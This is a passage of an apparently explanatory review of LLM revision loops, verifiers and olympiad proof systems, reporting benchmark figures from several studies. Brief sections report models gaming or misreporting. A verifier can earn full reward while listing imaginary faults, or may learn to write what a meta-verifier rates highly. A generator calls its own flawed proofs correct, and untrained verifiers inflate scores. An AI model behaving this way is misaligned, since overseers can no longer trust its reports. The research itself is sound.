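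Far fewer first drafts were in range, between 7% and 60% depending on the model. This was partly because the prompt asked for "at most" the target number of words, while the program also rejected drafts that were too short. The median first draft from GLM-4.5-Air was 23% of the target length, so it followed the prompt but failed the check. An exact checker can therefore enforce a criterion before the prompt includes it.

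### Drafts that return word for word

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, 83% of the 12,170 failed runs contained a draft identical, character for character, to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues call the ending a terminal fixed point if the last three drafts are the same. They call it a terminal cycle if the run ends with a block of two, three or four drafts, not all identical, that appears twice in a row. The invented run ends in a terminal cycle of two drafts.

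| Pattern in failed runs | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal fixed point | 55% | 49% | 71% |
| Terminal cycle | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| Other repetition | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| No repetition | 15% | 21% | 10% |

These patterns cover at most nine drafts, so they do not prove that a run would repeat itself forever, but they do show what a non-terminating loop usually looks like. GPT-5.5 had been instructed to leave good sentences alone when it stopped changing its conference abstracts. Here the model often returned the same text even though the program reported in every round that the draft had failed and why.

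The locally run models always chose the most probable next word, which may encourage repetition. But adding randomness did not help much in a check on 60 length tasks. The success rate rose from 83% to 84% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 37% to 39% for Gemma 2 9B, and fell from 18% to 13% for Qwen3 14B.

Repetition also predicts later failure. Jiang and colleagues took the 6,274 length runs that were still unsolved after four revisions and compared runs with the same model, current error and earlier progress. If all of a run's revisions so far had been repeats, its odds of succeeding in the remaining rounds were about one-twentieth of the odds for a run with no repeats. For example, a run that would otherwise have had an even chance would have less than a 5% chance. This is only a correlation, since some hidden difficulty in the task may cause both the repetition and the failure. An exact repeat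 is still a useful signal for a stopping rule, because a program can detect it by comparing texts.

For most models, 24 extra rounds rescued almost none of the failed runs. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs, 24 from each of six models, up to round 32. Twelve succeeded, 113 were still failing at the end, and 19 filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Ten of the twelve successes came from Llama 3.1 8B, while GLM-4 9B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 8B had none. Because the researchers selected only runs that had failed, the figures do not measure how much a longer limit would help across all tasks.

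The growing record of failed drafts might make a model keep repeating itself. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took runs that had just repeated a draft and continued each one twice, once with the full dialogue and once with only the task, the current draft and the program's latest report. On length tasks, erasing the history raised the share of runs whose next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose much less, from 9 to 18 of 83 runs for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. The gain for Llama is of borderline statistical significance.

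On lexical and compositional tasks, erasing the history changed the share of new drafts by anything from −61 to +36 points across nine combinations of model and task, while success moved by a few points at most in eight of them. Some of the negative results arose because a model repeated itself in its very first revision. Erasing the history then recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and in 199 of 209 such cases the model wrote the same text again. Leaving these cases out turned a negative effect on new drafts into a positive one in two of the nine combinations, both with Qwen3 14B. Even when the model did write a new draft, it was usually wrong too.

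### Critiques written with the answer in view

A word count can reveal an error but not how to fix it, so richer feedback might work better. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such feedback on three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model had up to ten attempts at each question and stopped once it was right. Between attempts, it received a critique from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. GPT-4.1 mini had to explain the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared.

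Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback they received. On the science questions in GPQA, the shortfall was 3% to 8%.

Detailed critiques helped Llama 4 Maverick reach 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5% with critiques and 85.9% without. GPQA questions have four options, so even without critiques, a solver that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by the fourth attempt, but the models often returned to the same one or two options.

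Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify why Claude still got some questions wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to resistance, where the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude did not use it. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

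"Resistance" describes a model's behavior without explaining it, since a model that cannot carry out a correction looks the same as one that ignores it. With feedback, Claude became almost perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% on an unfamiliar version that applies the rules of base 16. That looks more like a lack of skill than a tendency to ignore feedback. The feedback model also struggled with that arithmetic, but the solvers fell short even after allowing for its errors.

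A model may sometimes be right to keep its answer after a critique. In one published example, Llama 4 Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answers "wheat", citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. When told that this is the wrong crop, it gives the same answer for the same reason. Histories of the Green Revolution commonly begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key may be wrong. A word counter avoids this kind of dispute, so the failures on length tasks are stronger evidence about the generator.

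The most effective remedy was to generate 25 answers in each round and discard any the model had already tried. This raised accuracy, but not to the target. The researchers found no link between resistance and the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models were stuck on different questions, so it might help to pass a question that one model keeps getting wrong to another. The near-perfect scores in RefineBench's guided setting show that resistance is weaker on some tasks than others.

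### Planning after GPT-4

GPT-4's 40% score on Blocksworld no longer shows how well models can plan. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks and 52.8% of the disguised versions, though its accuracy fell quickly on larger problems. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen for high complexity. Two conventional planning programs with a five-minute limit solved 22 and 13 of them.

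*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models answered without tools or feedback, and VAL, the same program that Stechly and colleagues had used, checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 within half an hour per task, using far less computing power. When all the names were replaced by random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

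Gemini solved all 45 tasks about tightening nuts with spanners but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Corrêa and colleagues did not test whether a revision loop would have let Gemini solve the 115 tasks it missed.

A model can receive exact feedback on a failure and still be unable to fix it. On the writing tasks in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, the strongest models of 2026 solved nearly every task. GPT-5.6 Sol left 3 of its 1,440 tasks unsolved and Claude Opus 5 left 15. Qwen3 1.7B received equally exact feedback but left about 1,190 unsolved.

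## Hard problems judged by a trained verifier

No program as simple as a word counter can check the answer to a hard maths problem without an answer key, so a revision loop working on such a problem usually relies on a model as verifier. The loop is useful when the model can judge work it cannot yet produce, since a model that could already solve the problem reliably would hardly need the loop.

### The generation-verification gap

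Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how good a judge is by using it to filter answers. For a generator G and a verifier V,

gap(G, V) = accuracy of G's answers after V filters them − accuracy of all G's answers

The generation-verification gap is the difference in accuracy between the answers a verifier accepts and all the answers the model generates. In one example, a model makes five attempts to work out how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes at $12 an hour, and three are right. The verifier accepts three answers, of which two are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

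The earlier formula for accepted drafts shows what the gap depends on. If a draft is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right drafts with probability s and wrong ones with probability f, then

gap = p(1 − p)(s − f)/(ps + (1 − p)f)

The gap is positive whenever s is greater than f and p is not zero, so even a poor verifier can help a little. When p is zero, the gap is zero however good the verifier is, and only feedback that changes the drafts can help.

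Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from 2024 and earlier that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The smallest models gained nothing with nearly every method of asking for a verdict. With some methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

The benefit of filtering also depends on which model generates the answers and which verifies them. When Qwen-2 0.5B answered school maths problems, filtering its answers with the 72B model raised accuracy by 24.9 points. Filtering the 72B model's answers with the 0.5B model lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, while the 72B model gained 2.4 points by filtering its own. Better generators make errors that are harder to spot, and *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same with newer models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily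 in Claude's work than in the work of the other two, stronger models.

On trivia questions the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen-2, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. Although the rules for checking a 4-by-4 sudoku are simple, filtering raised only the 72B model's accuracy on these puzzles, from 8.8% to 25.8%, and did not improve the smaller models' accuracy. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also reports a gap in creative writing, which was larger for Qwen3-8B than for Qwen3-4B.

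The gap shrinks if a model keeps training on the answers it has accepted. In experiments by Song and colleagues, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. They suggest that the model fails to recognise rare correct answers and so learns to stop producing them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between solving and judging ability to model where such training levels off.

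### Right answers that models fail to pick

A positive gap can still leave many right answers unused. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, an abstract on the ICML website, Jain had two models generate eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems and pick one. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%). Jain calls this shortfall the self-verification cliff.

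GPT-5.4-mini achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. The 36% figure implies that a single answer from GPT-5.4-mini was right about 35% of the time. Selecting answers by its own judgement therefore raised its accuracy by about seven percentage points, and perfect selection would have added another 13.

Jain reports that the cliff was larger for the stronger generator and describes it as a structural ceiling on self-improvement. Two models are too few to establish either claim. Compared with self-selection, a stronger verifier from another model family raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. With 86 problems, those differences are three and two problems, so they could easily be chance.

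*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from 2,918 problem-model pairs. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each maths problem four times, and a checker could overturn the majority answer when the four disagreed. When the models checked their own answers, accuracy fell 2.2 to 3.3 points below the majority vote, depending on the problem set. When the much larger gpt-oss-120b checked the same answers with the same prompt, accuracy rose 3.5 to 5.9 points above the majority vote.

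The ratio s/f explains the difference. On school maths, an answer that appeared in three of the four attempts was right 78% of the time, and one that appeared once was right 10% of the time. To justify choosing the single answer over the other three, the checker must be about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. The ratio was 1.6 for models checking themselves and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found a similar weakness in untrained verifiers with up to 7 billion parameters. When the verifier and the majority disagreed and exactly one of them was right, the verifier was right at most a third of the time.

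However, gpt-oss-120b may judge well because it can solve the problems itself. Half of the problems were altered versions of ones it had already answered correctly while the researchers were building the test. It also gained 2.8 to 6.7 points on the unaltered half, but Agrawal and colleagues did not measure its score when answering those problems directly. If it would have scored higher that way, there would be little reason to have it choose among a weaker model's answers.

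How much a verifier helps may depend on how different it is from the generator, as well as how strong it is. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verification helps less as the two models become more alike, and works best when they come from different model families.

### Judging and solving as separate skills

A model that solves problems well does not always judge solutions well. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both skills on university-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. Claude Opus 4.8 proved 59% of the undergraduate problems and DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved 54%, but Claude rejected only 38% of invalid proofs, while DeepSeek rejected 71%.

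Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which could prove only 27% of the undergraduate problems. The training data included about 2,000 proofs annotated by mathematicians. On 94 held-out proofs, training raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 52% to 77% and the share of valid proofs it accepted from 76% to 81%. GPT-5.5, which could prove 64.5% of the problems, rejected 80% of the invalid proofs and accepted 63% of the valid ones.

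So a model that is weak at writing proofs can learn to judge them about as well as a much stronger model, but its training needed experts who could already judge them. Kong and colleagues also claim only that the skill carries over to unseen proofs, not to unseen problems, which would be harder.

Training a model to solve maths problems does not reliably make it better at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions, then tested how well they judged another model's solutions. Training the 1.5B model to solve left its judging accuracy at 46%, while training it to judge raised that to 62%. The 1.5B model trained to judge also ended up slightly better at solving than the one trained to solve. The difference in judging accuracy was much smaller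 for the 7B model, where training to solve raised it from 64% to 69% and training to judge raised it to 70%.

### Learning from a verifier that has seen the solution

A revision loop needs a verifier that can identify which solutions are wrong and where they go wrong. An answer key can be used to train the verifier to reject wrong solutions, but it doesn't show where the errors are. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a way to teach both skills without human annotations.

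In their loop, Qwen3-8B generates the solutions and, at first, also verifies them, using a different prompt. After a rejection, the generator receives only the problem, its last solution and the verifier's written feedback. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or after 20 rounds.

Wu and Raghunathan sorted maths problems by how often Qwen3-8B solved them in 32 attempts. The "hard" set contains problems it solved less than 20% of the time, and the "hardest" set contains those it never solved. Each test set has about 150 problems. Qwen3-8B may still have a small chance of solving the "hardest" problems, since a model with a 1.5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 32 attempts 62% of the time.

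With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy barely changed, much as model judges' scores had risen in the essay experiments. Running more rounds did not make the accepted solutions more reliable.

One of the problems is to find the limit, rounded down, of a sequence that begins with the numbers 1 to 2,020 and continues with each term equal to the average of the previous 2,020. The generator took the simple average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010, and the untrained verifier accepted this answer. The right answer is 1,347, because the later numbers stay in the average for longer and so count for more. On another problem, the verifier rejected a wrong answer of 54, recalculated it as 54, and wrote that the answer was correct after all, so a generator that follows this feedback will keep its mistake.

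The proposed remedy, self-trained verification, relies on the fact that flaws in a draft are easier to find by comparing it with a correct solution. The same model acts as teacher and student under different prompts. The teacher's prompt includes the problem, the draft and a reference solution, while the student's includes only the problem and the draft. Training makes the student's verdicts and feedback more like the teacher's. After training, the student checks drafts without reference solutions.

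The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

loss = mismatch with the teacher + λ × verdict loss

The student writes a verdict and feedback on one of the generator's drafts. The mismatch is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to possible wordings. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The verdict loss falls when the student accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

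The student writes the text used in this comparison, and this matters because the loop did not improve when Wu and Raghunathan instead trained the student to imitate feedback written by the teacher. They suggest that when a student trained this way writes on its own, it drifts into wording that its examples never covered. Kumar and colleagues had found a similar distribution shift when they trained a model on fixed examples of corrections.

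The student cannot detect a flaw that only the reference solution reveals. At best, it can learn what the teacher tends to write about similar drafts. The published examples fit this limitation. In the sequence problem, the trained verifier correctly objects to the simple average but does not explain how to weight the terms. In a problem about a slow watch, it rejects an elapsed time of 140 hours and then gives 140 hours as the correct figure.

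### Results on maths and science

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The loops ran for up to 20 rounds. The science questions come from SciKnowEval, a benchmark covering chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

| System | Maths, hardest | Maths, hard | Science, hardest | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
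| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | – | – | 8.0 | 23.6 |

On the hard set, Wu and Raghunathan's method improved accuracy by about a third over an untrained verifier. Their claim that it roughly doubles accuracy on hard maths applies to the hardest set, where about 94% of runs still ended without a right answer.

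Part of the advantage over larger models comes from the extra attempts. Qwen3-32B answered without a verifier, while Qwen3-8B could write up to 21 solutions and receive 20 critiques. On the hard maths set, Qwen3-8B beat the larger model even when its verifier was untrained.

The science results are more striking because the untrained loop gained almost nothing there. But Qwen3-235B did no better than the much smaller Qwen3-32B on these questions, so success on them may depend on something other than general ability. The trained verifier may have learned what kinds of answers this benchmark tends to count as correct, which the larger models had no opportunity to learn.

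Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with perfectly accurate ones to measure the effect of the feedback separately. On the hard maths set, feedback from the untrained model then raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a fixed message that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. With its own verdicts, the trained verifier had gained 6.8 points over the untrained one, so better feedback may account for about half of that gain. This is a rough estimate, because feedback may help more or less when the verdicts are unreliable.

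With the original generator, revising also worked better than drawing the same number of independent solutions and returning one that the verifier accepted, so the feedback did more than help select good attempts. Revising had no such advantage for a generator trained only to get its first answer right, presumably because it had never learned to use feedback.

Less resource-intensive ways of training the verifier did not work nearly as well. Rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped slightly. Having GPT-5.2 grade the verifier's feedback, as a stand-in for the verifier of verifiers in DeepSeekMath-V2, had little effect.

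The verifier can also be smaller than the generator. With Qwen3-8B as generator, a trained 4B verifier reached 26.4% on the hard maths set, close to the 27.4% for the trained 8B verifier. A trained 1.7B verifier reached 21.7%, slightly more than the untrained 8B verifier. Jain's finding that a verifier must be at least as capable as the generator may therefore apply only to verifiers without special training.

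### Problems without known answers

Reference solutions exist only for problems that somebody has already solved, but the verifier does not need them once it is trained. The method could therefore still work on unsolved problems if the verifier's skill carries over to them. The maths test gives limited support for this, because Wu and Raghunathan removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, but the rest came from the same collection and the same range of difficulty.

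They also tried training without reference solutions. The generator trained inside the loop and earned a reward when its final answer was right. The starting model had already stopped improving under ordinary training on the same problems. The table gives results for the two maths sets combined.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
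| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the gain remains without reference solutions, including on first attempts, where no verifier is involved. The reward still depends on known final answers, though these are easier to obtain than worked solutions.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using only the models' own verdicts instead of an answer key. Three rounds of training raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 31.0% to 44.1%, while training with true answers could bring it to 53.3%. A 12B model that revised its answers over several turns nearly closed the gap, scoring 52.8% against 53.6% with true answers.

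The difference was larger on harder puzzles. On those with six to eight people, three rounds of training on its own verdicts raised the 4B model's score from 10.3% to 19.7%. One such round followed by one with true answers raised it to 30.2%. Qi and colleagues conclude that training on its own verdicts may bring out abilities a model already has, but does not reliably teach it to solve much harder problems.

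Nobody yet knows whether self-trained verification does better in this respect. Wu and Raghunathan list larger models, programming and open-ended reasoning as open questions. Their tests also score only final answers, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. A research proof may have no final answer to compare, so its value depends on the reasoning. They could detect the untrained verifier's inflated scores only because they knew the right answers. On an unsolved problem, rising scores could mean that the solutions are improving or that the verifier's scores are becoming more inflated.

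## Olympiad proofs accepted by repeated model checks

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a world competition for school students, has six problems worth seven points each, and a correct answer with a faulty proof earns few points. Since 2025, several teams have built loops in which language models alone decide when an IMO proof is finished, without an answer key, reference solution or proof assistant.

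Models usually fail to solve Olympiad problems in a single attempt. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had three leading models each write 32 solutions to every problem of the 2025 Olympiad and choose their own best. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reports that a revision loop solved five of the six problems with each of the same models.

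### Five clean passes in a row

In each run, one model does all the work under different prompts:

1. It writes a solution. The prompt values rigour above reaching an answer and allows the model to report a partial result.
2. It reviews and improves the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) on reasoning in one call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft, so this step mainly gives it more room to work.
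3. As verifier, it writes a bug report. A critical error breaks the argument, and the verifier then checks only the parts that do not depend on it. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a proper argument, and the verifier assumes it and reads on.
4. It reviews the bug report and deletes any complaint that is mistaken. This step is optional.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
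6. It accepts a solution that passes verification five times, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps persist.

Huang and Yang report an accuracy of 85.7%, or 36 of 42 points, which presumably includes one point for Problem 6. They repeated the procedure until it produced a solution but do not say how many runs this took. Gemini at first had hints for two problems, which it later solved without them using more computation. The comparison with 32 single attempts therefore does not hold computing power constant. MathArena independently tested the loop with Gemini on a university competition held after Huang and Yang had published their code. It measured 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

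All three models failed on Problem 6, where the task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover a grid except for one square in each row and column. Gemini found a layout with 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no layout uses fewer. The attempted proof relied on every tile lying entirely to the left or right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be left of the uncovered square in one row and right of it in another.

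### How many wrong proofs pass

Huang and Yang observed that their verifier rarely missed a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed, but they did not measure this. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 60 other proof problems and had experts grade the results.

In their account, a run goes through at most 30 rounds of checking and fixing, and it ends without a solution after ten failed checks in a row. Up to 100 runs proceed in parallel until one returns a proof.

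The loop raised Gemini's score from 55.2% to 69.5% on 30 basic problems and from 17.6% to 24.8% on 30 advanced ones. On the advanced set, it returned proofs for all but two problems, and each of the 28 proofs had passed five checks in a row. Together they earned 52 of 210 points, so at most seven can have received full marks and at least 21 were wrong or incomplete. At most eight can have earned even six points, so minor slips do not explain these failures.

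The parallel runs probably contributed to the acceptance of wrong proofs, because each run is another chance to miss an error. If each run has a 3% chance of accepting a wrong proof, at least one of 100 independent runs will do so 95% of the time.

Huang and colleagues, who proposed rejecting a proof at the first error any check finds, tested a similar loop with the newer Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 Olympiad. A single attempt scored 13 points. A loop with 12 checks of the whole proof scored 17, and one with up to 15 checks of progressively smaller parts scored 22 with a quarter fewer tokens. Both loops lost two points on Problem 5, where the single attempt earned six. These are single results on six problems, so the ranking is tentative. The best score, 22, is still well below the 35 points for five complete solutions, which suggests that Huang and Yang's result depended partly on repeated runs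 or more lenient grading.

### Complaints about faults that do not exist

A loop that requires unanimous approval also needs a verifier that doesn't report errors that aren't there. Even if each check has only a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct proof, at least one of 64 independent checks will reject it 47% of the time.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that ordinary training can encourage such complaints. Their verifier lists a proof's faults and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal error. Mathematicians had scored the training proofs in the same way. If s is their score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earned a reward of

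1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score therefore earns the full reward even if every fault on its list is imaginary.

A second model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the faults listed in the verifier's report exist and justify the score. Shao and colleagues trained it on reports that mathematicians had graded, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the reward, some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than from better reports.

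Some models raise imaginary complaints far more often than others. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that their checks rejected but human graders had marked fully correct. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small model, 18 of 20 complaints were nonsense. For GPT-5, two of 20 were nonsense, and nine identified critical errors that the human graders had missed.

The generator in *DeepSeekMath-V2* had the opposite fault. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So Shao and colleagues trained it with a reward of 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a rating of its self-assessment. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A proof that scores 0 earns 0.24 if the model describes the faults accurately and 0 if it calls the proof complete.

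For the hardest problems, this trained generator also acts as the verifier. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round it takes the 64 best proofs and revises each one eight times, using a different report from the checks each time. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. The generator solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad this way and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

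Experts graded the final proofs, and every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the model typically found real faults in its own proofs. Repeated checking by one model separated good proofs from bad ones much better here than in Huang and Yang's loop, which relied on prompts. Shao and colleagues had trained their model to judge proofs.

### The Nemotron system at the 2026 Olympiad

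*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that officially took part in the 2026 Olympiad. It uses three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The general version is the one NVIDIA had already released. The example-trained version learned from proofs, revisions and verdicts written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The reward-trained version learned by writing proofs and receiving rewards based on model verdicts.

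In the first round, each of the three versions makes 16 attempts with each of eight prompts, producing 384 proofs. The prompts cover different approaches, such as starting with small lemmas or searching for counterexamples. The example-trained and reward-trained versions then judge every proof eight times each, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give it full marks. If none passes, the system takes up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, attaches up to eight critiques to each, and has the three versions write 192 revisions. It repeats this for at most eight rounds.

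A separate stage selects the proof to submit. Each version can contribute one finalist, and each of the three versions grades every finalist 16 times on the Olympiad's seven-point scale, using a prompt written for grading instead of criticism. The finalist with the highest average across its 48 marks is submitted. If the search accepts no proof, its highest-ranked proof becomes the only finalist and is submitted regardless of its marks.

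The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. The table shows the computing time in hours on one GB200, an NVIDIA processor.

| Problem | Points | GPU-hours to find the submitted proof | GPU-hours until the search stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 613 | 1,246 |
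| Total | 30 | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The models generated about 2.3 billion tokens, of which 707 million were enough to find all six submitted proofs. Nearly all progress came in the first 100 minutes of each 4.5-hour session.

The searches on Problems 3 and 6 ran until the deadline, so no proof of either had received unanimous approval. The acceptance rule worked as intended on all six problems. A contestant loses nothing by submitting a doubtful proof, but a system whose users rely on its answers could have withheld its proofs for those two problems.

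### Errors that every judge missed

During the contest, the system estimated its own total by rescaling the average verdict on its best proof of each problem. Afterwards, a jury of three models from other companies, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the same proofs. Both totals were about 32 points. Moshkov and colleagues trace the whole overestimate to Problems 3 and 6, where both evaluations gave too much credit, and suggest that the models, which come from four companies, share a blind spot.

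This is suggestive, but the gap is only two points. The official graders also had marking schemes that the models lacked, and a rescaled average of verdicts doesn't measure the same thing as an Olympiad mark. The two totals could agree even if the models had not missed the same error.

Moshkov and colleagues let the search on Problem 6 continue after the deadline. It found a better solution in the eighth round, after nearly eight and a half hours and another 890 GPU-hours, but the verifier still did not accept it. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave the solution four of seven points. The proof of Problem 3 did not improve.

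A separate audit of 300 proofs of practice problems provides clearer evidence of a shared error. The sample deliberately includes many proofs that were hard to judge. A proof counts as correct only if the jury gave it full marks.

| Judges | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reward-trained version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
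| Example-trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions (used in the contest) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All three versions | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The general version accepted nearly a third of the wrong proofs in all eight checks. If the checks were independent, each would have to accept a wrong proof about 87% of the time to produce that result. More likely, the general version accepts some wrong proofs almost every time, in which case a ninth check would change little.

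The contest rule accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Another had a trivial flaw and scored six. The last scored zero because it relied on a symmetry that does not hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer. That proof had received full marks in all 24 judgements. The true rate of false acceptance may be higher than 1.1%, because the jury was too generous on Problems 3 and 6 and may have overlooked errors here too.

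Requiring unanimity rejects four-fifths of the correct proofs, but this does less harm than a false acceptance, which ends the search on a wrong proof. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if nothing better appears. Discarding drafts early is more harmful. Moshkov and colleagues tried a filter that gave each first draft three quick judgements and kept the best 32. In 44% of the problems they examined, it discarded the draft from which the full system had later developed an accepted proof.

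### What different models, prompts and roles add

A second model helps most clearly with writing proofs. On 30 practice problems, doubling the reward-trained version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14. Using about the same number of tokens on 64 attempts by the example-trained version instead raised it to 15. The jury's total for the best proof of each problem rose from 135 points to 139 with the doubled attempts and to 159 with the example-trained version's attempts. The general version's attempts added no further problems in that round.

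The choice of which model to add to the panel affects how many wrong proofs it catches. The example-trained version alone accepted eight wrong proofs in the audit. The reward-trained version's votes removed six of them, and the general version's removed only two. If the three versions' errors were unrelated, fewer than one wrong proof would be expected to pass all 24 judgements at the rates in the table, but two did. The numbers are small, but some overlap in errors is unsurprising because all three are versions of one model.

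A single model can sometimes be enough. In another test, the example-trained version wrote, checked and revised every proof itself, accepting a proof only after judging it at least 60 times and giving it full marks each time. It accepted proofs for 21 of the 30 problems, and the jury gave every one full marks. In the same test, the general version accepted proofs for 23 problems, but at least three of those proofs fell short of full marks. Verdicts and reviews of verdicts made up about 70% of the example-trained version's training data, which may explain why it judged more strictly.

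The effect of the prompts is harder to isolate because Moshkov and colleagues varied the model in their comparisons. They used eight prompts to make the first drafts less alike. In the final selection, a new prompt and a new scale could change how the finalists ranked, but the same three versions still judged them.

Huang and Yang's review of the bug report and Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier both remove false complaints, but neither adds complaints about errors the verifier missed. This could affect training. In the last two training rounds described in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, models labelled the proofs without human help. The verifier examined each proof several times, the meta-verifier reviewed any complaints, and a proof with no confirmed fault could receive the label "correct". Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. But a wrong proof whose errors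 escape every check gets the same label, and the next verifier learns to approve it.

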